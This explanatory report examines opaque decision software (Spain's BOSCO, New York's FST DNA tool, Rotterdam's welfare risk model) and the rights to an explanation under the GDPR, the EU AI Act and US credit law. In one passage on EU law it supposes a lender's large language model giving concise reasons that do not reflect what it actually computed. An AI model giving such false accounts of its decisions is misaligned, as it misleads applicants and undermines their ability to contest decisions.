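The government has still not handed over the code. Civio's *Management Report 2025* records that it had not arrived by the end of that year, and *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, an appeal for members published more than a year after the judgment, reports that Civio was still waiting. So nobody outside the government knows whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio found in 2019. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a project in which Civio will cite the judgment in new requests to other Spanish agencies and record which refuse.

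Even the complete code would leave some refusals unexplained. BOSCO relies on records held by the tax agency and the social security system, so an error in those records can cause a wrong refusal even when the code is correct. The code also would not show how many of the half million refusals were mistaken. To find out, the ministry would have to rerun the old applications under corrected rules. Neither problem arises because the program is too complex for people to follow. Secrecy was the main obstacle in BOSCO's case, and much of it remains.

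### What an expert found in New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for DNA samples containing material from several people. Like TrueAllele, it produced a likelihood ratio. According to IBTimes UK's *US judge makes source code for controversial DNA analysis software public*, FST was used in over a thousand cases between 2011 and the start of 2017, when the laboratory replaced it.

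Defence lawyers had asked for the code for years. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reported that in July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, found it relevant to a hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible and allowed a review under a protective order. In 2017 she lifted the order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reported that the public could now also read two defence experts' statements without the earlier redactions.

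Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later supported Pickett's request in New Jersey, was one of the people who examined the program. The review found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. Under certain conditions, this function left part of the DNA evidence out of the calculation.

A DNA profile records which variants a person has at a number of places on the genome, called loci. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them. If a mixed sample contains nearly all the common variants at some locus, almost anybody would fit there, so the locus seems to provide little evidence. FST's hidden function dropped such loci. But a suspect might have a variant at that locus that is missing from the sample, which would count in the suspect's favour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other loci give a ratio of 1,000 and the doubtful one gives 0.2. The overall ratio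 is then 200 with the doubtful locus included and 1,000 with it dropped.

Reading the code could show that the function existed and might hurt a defendant, but not how often it came into play or whether it tended to help or harm over many samples. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, therefore ran the program on 439 mixtures of known composition from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7 percent). This skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

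The laboratory stood by its program, and the dispute was partly about what counts as a significant change. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) examined seemingly minor changes made to the method and code after validation. One of the groups supporting Pickett later raised the same problem with TrueAllele, whose validation studies were older than the version used in his case. Without the code or its change log, an outsider may not even know that another version exists.

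A skew across 439 laboratory samples doesn't show that FST misled a jury about any particular defendant. Christopher Flood, a defence lawyer, told ProPublica that everyone who had been the subject of an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was. To do so, each would need the DNA data from their own case, a working copy of the program and an expert to compare results with and without the function. Clarkson University, where several of the researchers worked, offers separate documentation with most of what is needed to run FST, which suggests the published code was not enough on its own.

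The comparison would also leave the defendant with two likelihood ratios and, as with TrueAllele, no true value to check them against. Experts can explain why the two differ and argue over which assumptions are better, but the uncertainty lies in the statistics of mixed DNA, and even perfectly readable code would not remove it. The program's workings, however, were intelligible once someone with the right training could see them, so FST's opacity came first from secrecy and then from an expertise gap.

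### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to help choose which of them to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city later took over development. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data after freedom-of-information requests, and published its findings with the magazine *WIRED* in March 2023.

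The model was a gradient boosting machine, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier trees. It had 500 trees, like the invented lender's model earlier, and 315 inputs. Some inputs were administrative facts, such as age. Others recorded the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sport, or a caseworker's impression of them.

Before they ran anything, the journalists could see from the list of inputs that the city was scoring people on intimate and subjective matters. The instructions for preparing the data showed that, for some written comments by caseworkers, the system recorded only whether there was a comment, so a kind remark and a damning one could have the same effect on the score.

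The trees themselves were much less informative to read. The file contains no instruction to suspect women or people who speak little Dutch, so the journalists had to run the model to find out how it treated them. They changed one characteristic of a profile while holding the others constant, and compared the scores of different groups. They found that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity, that language ability was among the characteristics that raised a person's score, and that the model was little better than a random draw at selecting people for investigation.

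These findings about the model's behaviour were enough to criticise the city for using it, but they don't provide a general rule for how the model weighs a characteristic such as weak Dutch. The obstacle is the same as with the lender's 500 trees. An investigator can test each of the 315 inputs separately for a given person, but a tree can combine several inputs at once, and there are 49,455 pairs and more than five million sets of three.

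The model had learned from people whom the city had already investigated. If a group appeared often among the proven cases, the journalists could not tell whether its members had broken the rules more often or officials had looked harder at them in earlier years, because the weights reflect both possibilities in the same way. To separate them, somebody would have to investigate a random sample of recipients and see how often each group had broken the rules. Better tools for reading the model would not fill this gap in the evidence.

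Only the first of these two difficulties is intrinsic opacity. A city using an ordinary interpretable model, or no model at all, could have avoided the second by collecting better data. People often confuse the two, perhaps because both leave an affected person without an answer.

### Reading compared with running

| System | What outsiders learned by reading | What they learned by running it | What neither settled |
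|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | The specification left out people who were entitled to the discount | Nothing yet, as they do not have the program | How many refusals were wrong |
| FST | An undisclosed function dropped evidence | It affected 104 of 439 test samples and favoured false inclusion | Which likelihood ratio was right |
| Rotterdam | The model used subjective inputs, and some comments became a yes or no | Scores differed by gender and language, and predictions were poor | A general rule for the scores, and true rates of rule-breaking |

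Reading worked best where reviewers had something to compare the text with. Civio had the regulation, and the reviewers of FST had the laboratory's own account of its method. Both found a mismatch between two documents that should have agreed. Rotterdam's 500 trees had no such counterpart, because no official had ever decided how much suspicion a given characteristic deserved. A reader could still check the city's choice of inputs, which people had made.

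Investigators can measure the size of an effect by running the system, whether its model is learned or written by hand, but they find only what they think to test. Someone who had fed samples to FST without seeing the code would have received plausible ratios, with no sign that the program had discarded part of the evidence. The informative test compared results with and without the function that discarded it, so the researchers had to know the function existed and be able to switch it off.

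The terms of a disclosure can rule out this combination. AlgorithmWatch describes a German case in which the authorities let a person see the source code of an auditing tool, but only on a screen at the education ministry. Under those conditions, a skilled reader might have spotted FST's hidden function but could not have run 439 samples through the program. What a disclosure can reveal therefore depends partly on whether it provides a text to read or a working program.

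No affected person produced any of the three analyses alone. Refused applicants could supply the clue that exposed BOSCO's errors because each knew facts about their own case that the program had ignored. A defendant has no comparable way to tell that a likelihood ratio is five times too high. Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not tell from a letter about an investigation that their language ability had contributed to it.

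A more recent Spanish example is close to the opposite extreme, with little left to decipher. Since 1993, Spanish prisons have used a table of risk variables to help decide who may leave on temporary release. In 2025, Civio analysed 250 court decisions that dealt with the table and published a simulator that lets people see how it works. But nobody has updated the table since 1993, and a prisoner who understands every point in the score still can't tell whether it predicts anything about prisoners today. That depends on what happened after past releases, which the table doesn't show.

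## What must an explanation contain under EU law?

Refused applicants in Spain and welfare recipients in Rotterdam depended on journalists to find out how software had assessed them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to obtain information themselves about automated decisions that affect them. Its wording is so brief that scholars disagreed for years over whether it creates a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the main question in February 2025.

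### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the regulation's own example. Controllers may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

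Three other articles require controllers to tell people about automated decision-making. Controllers must do so when they collect data from the person (Article 13), when they obtain the data elsewhere (Article 14), and when the person asks (Article 15). In each case, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

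None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the proper safeguards. Recitals help judges interpret an EU law but do not create duties themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted to make explanation one of the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in a recital, which is not binding. They also argued that a controller usually gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it decides anything, so the notice can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, which they took to mean future ones. On this view a lender could comply by outlining its scoring method,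 without saying why it refused a particular applicant.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that its purpose is to let her use her other rights. Nobody can sensibly contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on. Selbst and Powles also doubted that the system and the decision can be separated so neatly, because anyone with a full description of a deterministic system and a person's data can work out the decision. In the refused-loan example, anyone who has the scorecard table and the applicant's file can work out her 55 points. An outline of the scorecard would not be enough, so much of the dispute was about how detailed the description must be.

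### When a score counts as a decision

Courts could not settle what an explanation must contain until it was clear who owed it. In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA's records contained no missed payments or other negative entries about her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA sent a general list of the types of data it used and withheld the formulas as business secrets. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse thought this sufficient, so she took the commissioner to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden.

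SCHUFA itself had not refused her anything. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell her the logic behind its score, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it had not made and could not see. The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the CJEU, which closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated*, the court held that a bureau that produces a score automatically is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

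This puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. It also makes the right to an explanation depend on how someone else used the score, which the person scored may be unable to find out.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The case that determined the content of the right concerned a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

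That ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. CK sued again. The new judge had to specify exactly what the agency must hand over, and appointed an expert to work it out. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records, the expert listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
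- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

For the invented borrower, this list would amount to the scorecard, with its cut-offs and her points on each line. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

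CK had good reason to want to check, because the agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, yet she was rated in the actual profile as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Viennese judge saw clear signs that the information was false, and doubted that a right of access had any value if a controller could satisfy it with incorrect information.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges read the article in light of Recital 71 and its purpose of letting people express their view and contest the decision, a reading close to Selbst and Powles's argument.

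The judges left the Viennese court to decide what information CK should get, rather than adopting the expert's list. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would tell the invented borrower that she would have passed if she had missed no payments.

The judges said that CK could demand the real profile under her ordinary right of access to her data, and that the agency must explain why its result differed from the good score.

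### Formulas and secrets

Paragraph 59 of the judgment concerns the expertise gap. A controller does not comply by merely sending a complex mathematical formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under this rule, the lender that published its scorecard as a logistic regression would have disclosed the whole model without explaining it. It would have to convert the weights back into points or sentences. The rule also prohibits the tactic Pasquale called obfuscation, at least when the recipient is an affected person.

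However, a short explanation can be much harder to verify. A borrower with the full table can recalculate her score and catch a mistake, but if she learns only that a lower card balance would have meant approval, she has to take the lender's word for it. The expert's list would have let CK check the agency's account, perhaps with help, though a plain-language counterfactual is easier to understand. The ruling requires the explanation to match what the controller did, but it doesn't give the recipient the materials to check that.

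The data protection authority or the court does the checking instead. Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to one of them, which then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A controller can no longer decide the matter alone, but an authority could still look at a formula and agree that it should stay secret. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* therefore goes slightly too far when it summarises the judgment as saying that controllers cannot invoke trade secrecy to refuse access.

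In the EU procedure, an official reads the secret material and the affected person may see only the part disclosed after the balancing, whereas in Pickett's case the defendant's own expert would read the code. Data protection officials have a legal duty of professional secrecy, which lowers the risk of leaks. But the official needs the expertise that the affected person lacked. The judge in Vienna had to appoint an expert, and the Hessian commissioner had accepted SCHUFA's argument that revealing its weightings would make it lose a competitive advantage.

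### Can a firm explain a model it does not understand?

Under paragraph 61, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data went into the decision. The complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. Whether a firm can comply when nobody there understands the model depends on how much the quoted phrase covers.

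The lender with 500 decision trees can list the facts about the applicant that the model used and report that a lower card balance would have led to approval. Both statements are short and true, and the lender can make them without knowing why the trees treat balances as they do. If the law requires no more than this, almost any model can meet the requirement, provided the firm can run it on altered data.

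A stricter reading would start from paragraph 56, where the judges said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to make full use of their right to contest it. The lender would also have to explain how its model weighs card balances in general, which it cannot do both briefly and accurately. Since complexity is no excuse, the lender would be breaking the law until it switched to a model it could explain.

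The judgment doesn't say that, and its wording better fits the more lenient reading. Paragraph 61 ties the explanation to knowing which data the controller used, and under paragraph 62 a counterfactual may be enough. The firm must report what the model does in a particular person's case, which an expert with full access can nearly always find out. So the duty probably does not remove intrinsic opacity or forbid models that have it.

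Compliance is harder when the lender uses a large language model. Suppose a lender gave one the whole application, including a letter in the applicant's own words, and asked for a decision with reasons. The reasons might be concise and intelligible without describing what the model had computed. A list of the data used would include every sentence in the letter, and a trivial rewording might reverse the result. A lender that simply forwarded the model's reasons could be giving the applicant a false account of the decision, when the explanation must describe what was "actually applied".

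A counterfactual can also be accurate but useless as advice. If CK's date of birth or address had lowered her score, she could not have changed her date of birth and would probably not have moved house to get a phone contract. She could still have used the information to argue that the assessment was unfair. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* warns that data such as place of residence may correlate with default without reflecting a person's ability to pay. It argues that scoring should use only data that directly show whether the person can afford the contract.

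### How national courts and authorities have applied the ruling

The Wiesbaden court returned to the 85.96 percent score in late 2025. According to PPC Land, it found that SCHUFA must tell the woman which of her data it used to calculate the score, rank them by influence, and say how a change in each would have altered the result. SCHUFA must also explain why these kinds of data predict creditworthiness, whether her neighbourhood affected the score, and why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, exact weights and comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal against its ruling.

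This is more than the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested. Ranking the factors describes the model, but explaining why a factor predicts default requires going back to the data about past borrowers. A bureau can explain in one sentence why missed payments predict default. For a factor that matters only in combination with several others, it may be able to report only that the data showed a correlation.

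SCHUFA had also undermined its claim to secrecy. In April 2025 it announced a new score that would replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria, each with published points, so that consumers could calculate their scores themselves. The Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason why a company about to publish its new scoring method should withhold an explanation of the old score.

Other decisions require a similar level of detail. The Regional Court of Bayreuth held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that the explanation must state which inputs counted, how, and with what weight. In October 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ordered a credit agency to name the specific personal data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind a score, explain the importance of each input, and describe how the score might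 affect future contracts. That order was not yet final when the authority reported it. Some German rulings reported in 2025, however, let credit agencies withhold their weightings as trade secrets.

A new section of Germany's federal data protection act, due to take effect in November 2026, also sets out transparency requirements for scoring. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), described the section as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

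People have had more trouble proving that the right to an explanation applies to them. In 2021, an Austrian man asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up two years earlier. A poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and a lower court held that this possibility was enough for the right to apply. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned that judgment in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company had made any particular decision about him on the basis of the score. The higher regional court in Munich took a comparable view of a claim to stop scoring altogether (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score*, 2025).

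These courts are applying the *SCHUFA* test as written, since a score harms no one if nobody relied on it. But the evidence of reliance is in the files of the company that received the score, so secrecy stops claimants before they reach the question of what an explanation must contain. LG Bayreuth handled this better by presuming that the score was decisive where a company pays a bureau for scores, unless the bureau shows otherwise. The presumption is reasonable because a company that buys a score for each application probably uses it, and the bureau can ask its customer whether it did.

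Articles 13 and 14 ought to reduce the problem, because they require controllers to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, but one complainant in Austria received no such notice. According to noyb, the privacy organisation that represented the complainant, the credit agency KSV1870 scored them automatically, and the energy company Unsere Wasserkraft then automatically refused them a contract. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had breached Article 22 and its duties to inform and to give access. It prohibited the agency from calculating and passing on scores about the complainant for automated decisions without consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Article 22's ban on automated decisions did more for this complainant than an explanation would have.

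Another limit comes from the definition of personal data. A man in Austria argued that the statistical criteria behind his score were data about him, because the bureau had applied them based on his age and address. A court agreed in November 2025, but PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports a later ruling the other way. People can therefore obtain their own address from a bureau as personal data, but not the default rate it assigns to their district. They would have to learn about the district's effect on their score through the explanation. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a new reference to the CJEU about automated credit checks, which will give the court another chance to clarify the rules.

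### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender can avoid it by having an employee genuinely consider each score together with other evidence. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a second explanation right that applies to such mixed decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to demand an explanation from the deployer of a "high-risk" AI system when a decision about them is based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, which includes credit scoring. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure are exempt. The right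 applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent one, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated, including scores on which others draw strongly | Based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Who explains | The controller, which may be the credit bureau | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The role of the system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

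The content is different too. An employer could explain "the role of the AI system" by saying that a recruiter saw only the twenty highest-ranked of 400 applicants. That would be useful to a rejected applicant, and the employer can say it without knowing anything about the model. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" may require more. If the employer rejected her because of her rank, it probably couldn't explain the decision without saying what lowered her rank.

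To explain a decision, the deployer needs information from the provider. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. "Where applicable" weakens the duty, because a provider whose system has no such features can apparently comply by describing none. The deployer would then owe an explanation and have only the output to base it on. Since *SCHUFA*, the GDPR has avoided this problem for credit scores by requiring the credit bureau itself to provide the explanation.

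Article 86 would probably not have helped the applicants whom BOSCO refused. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, but BOSCO follows rules that people wrote. A program like this probably falls outside the Act, no matter how opaque it is to the people it affects.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

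The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections, which include Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 86 keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, because it belongs to Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise cautions that the Omnibus is not a blanket postponement and that each provision keeps its own date.

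Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is much less clear that anyone can use it yet. One reason is that the rules defining "high-risk" are among those postponed. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. But the classification rules exclude some listed systems from the high-risk category, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, and until those rules apply nobody can say with certainty which systems are excluded.

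The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it provides that "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. If that date is 2 December 2027, every high-risk system in use today predates it, and none can yet have undergone the change that would bring it under the Act. A bank that refuses a loan in December 2026 would therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

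The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, saying that older systems escape "those requirements", meaning the postponed duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is not one of those duties, so on this reading the right to an explanation would be usable now. The legislature's decision to delay other chapters but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, supports this reading. The exemption's wording still favours the broader reading, because it refers to the whole regulation and expressly excepts only the prohibited practices in Article 5. The broader reading is also more practical, because otherwise deployers would have to give explanations for sixteen months before providers had to supply the information for them.

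Article 86 is most likely in force but with almost no practical effect before December 2027. After that, older systems will remain exempt until their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For the next few years, people who want an explanation will depend mostly on the GDPR.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a second omnibus regulation, on data, cybersecurity and privacy. The draft would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then automate refusals more easily, but they would still have to explain them to the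 people they refuse.

Another proposed change could affect explanations more directly by letting controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might raise this objection against a borrower who asks about her score because she intends to sue, although the CJEU has held that the explanation is meant to enable people to contest the decision.

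Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* on 13 August that the European Parliament was still considering the draft and a committee decision was pending. Members had published their amendments in late July, and further negotiations between the EU institutions seemed likely. Under the Commission's version, most of the changes would take effect three days after publication.

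## What reasons must US lenders and other decision-makers give?

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that turns down an application, or takes adverse action on an existing account, must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, but it may keep its formula secret.

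### What the refusal letter must say

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, explains this duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the lender refused the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it must say so in the letter, even if she can't see how that relates to repayment. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the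 residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders usually meet the duty to give reasons by sending reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered a score. Adding a human reviewer does not remove this duty, although it can under the GDPR. If a score falls between automatic approval and automatic refusal and an employee then refuses the loan, the letter must give reasons from both the scoring and the employee's review.

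If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about her credit. These factors explain the credit bureau's score, and under the commentary they do not replace the reasons for the lender's own decision. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant with a good score because of her income, which US bureaus generally leave out of their scores. The Act also covers some refusals based on information from other third parties or from the lender's affiliates, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains.

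### How points become reasons

Suppose a lender's scorecard covers three factors and the pass mark is 105 (all figures are invented). An applicant gets 5 of 40 points for debt, 30 of 60 for income and 45 of 50 for payment history, a total of 80, and is refused. She lost 35 points for debt, 30 for income and 5 for payment history, so debt is the first reason for the refusal and income the second.

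Measuring from the maximum is the simplest method, but the CFPB's commentary describes two others. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose all applicants average 25, 40 and 38 points for the three factors, and those who just passed average 18, 48 and 42.

| Factor | Her points | Below the maximum | Below the average of all applicants | Below the average of those who just passed |
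|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5 | 35 | 20 | 13 |
| Income | 30 | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| Payment history | 45 | 5 | −7 | −3 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost more points on income than on debt, so the order of the reasons changes. The change hardly matters here because the letter can list both. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the choice of benchmark could determine which four the applicant is told about, and the commentary leaves that choice to the lender.

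Once the lender has chosen a benchmark, the division is exact, because the scorecard only adds:

score = s₁(debt) + s₂(income) + s₃(payment history)

Each term depends on only one factor, so raising the applicant's debt points from 5 to 25 would raise her total by 20 whatever her income. She differs from the average applicant by 103 − 80 = 23 points, which is the sum of the three differences in the table (20 + 10 − 7).

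Suppose the lender now adds a rule that deducts 30 points from anyone who has both high debt and low income. The applicant could recover all 30 points either by reducing her debt or by raising her income. If the lender attributes 30 points to each factor, its explanation adds up to 60 points, but she lost only 30. A 30-point bonus for people with both low debt and high income causes the opposite problem. Improving either factor alone would gain her nothing, so a lender that tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

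The model doesn't determine how to share out those 30 points, so the lender has to adopt a rule for it. (Shapley values, a widely used method, would assign 15 to each factor, which is also a convention.)

The lender with 500 decision trees has this difficulty throughout its model. Both methods in the commentary use a separate score for each of the applicant's factors, which the trees do not produce. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar", but without factor scores the lender has nothing to compare the results with. A lender can't name the *principal* reasons without ranking the factors. In this respect Regulation B is harder to apply to a complex model than the EU rule, which a counterfactual may satisfy.

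### The Bureau's circulars, and what binds lenders now

On 26 May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must explain their specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

In Circular 2023-03, released on 19 September 2023, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders could tick a reason from the checklist in its sample forms when that reason did not accurately or specifically identify why their model had refused someone. Often they could not, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). If a model refuses someone for a reason that is not on the form, the lender has to write in that reason itself.

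The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau said that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

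*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026. Its number and content closely resemble those of Circular 2022-03, so it may be a mistaken reference to that earlier circular.

The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, and neither contains an exception for complex models. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular therefore still holds despite its withdrawal, and a lender that must give accurate reasons but can't is breaking the law. The withdrawal of the 2023 circular matters more, because how specific a reason must be is a matter of degree, and under the commentary "length of residence" is specific enough.

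The Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons, but one removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group. If a lender's stated reasons reveal such a policy, the applicant can no longer rely on that test to challenge it. NCLC's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections* reports a pending lawsuit to overturn the rule.

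It is less certain whether anyone will enforce the duty to give reasons. When the Bureau withdrew the circulars, it pointed out that states and other federal regulators share its responsibilities. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks and has published its own AI guidance. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the guidance fails to address the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

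### California's right of access

ECOA covers only credit. The FCRA also applies to employers and landlords who act on a report from a consumer reporting agency, but a firm that scores job applicants with its own software and data may not have to give them reasons under either statute. In 2024 the Bureau issued a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, but has since withdrawn it along with the others. California and Colorado have written broader rules that take effect on 1 January 2027.

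California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, part of its consumer privacy law, cover decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply to businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in annual revenue, process personal information from at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The regulations apply only when the technology makes the decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

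Before using the technology, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output, what role any human plays, and how it will decide about those who opt out. Afterwards, it must tell anyone who asks how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the output it produced for them, and how the business used that output. In many cases the business must also let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

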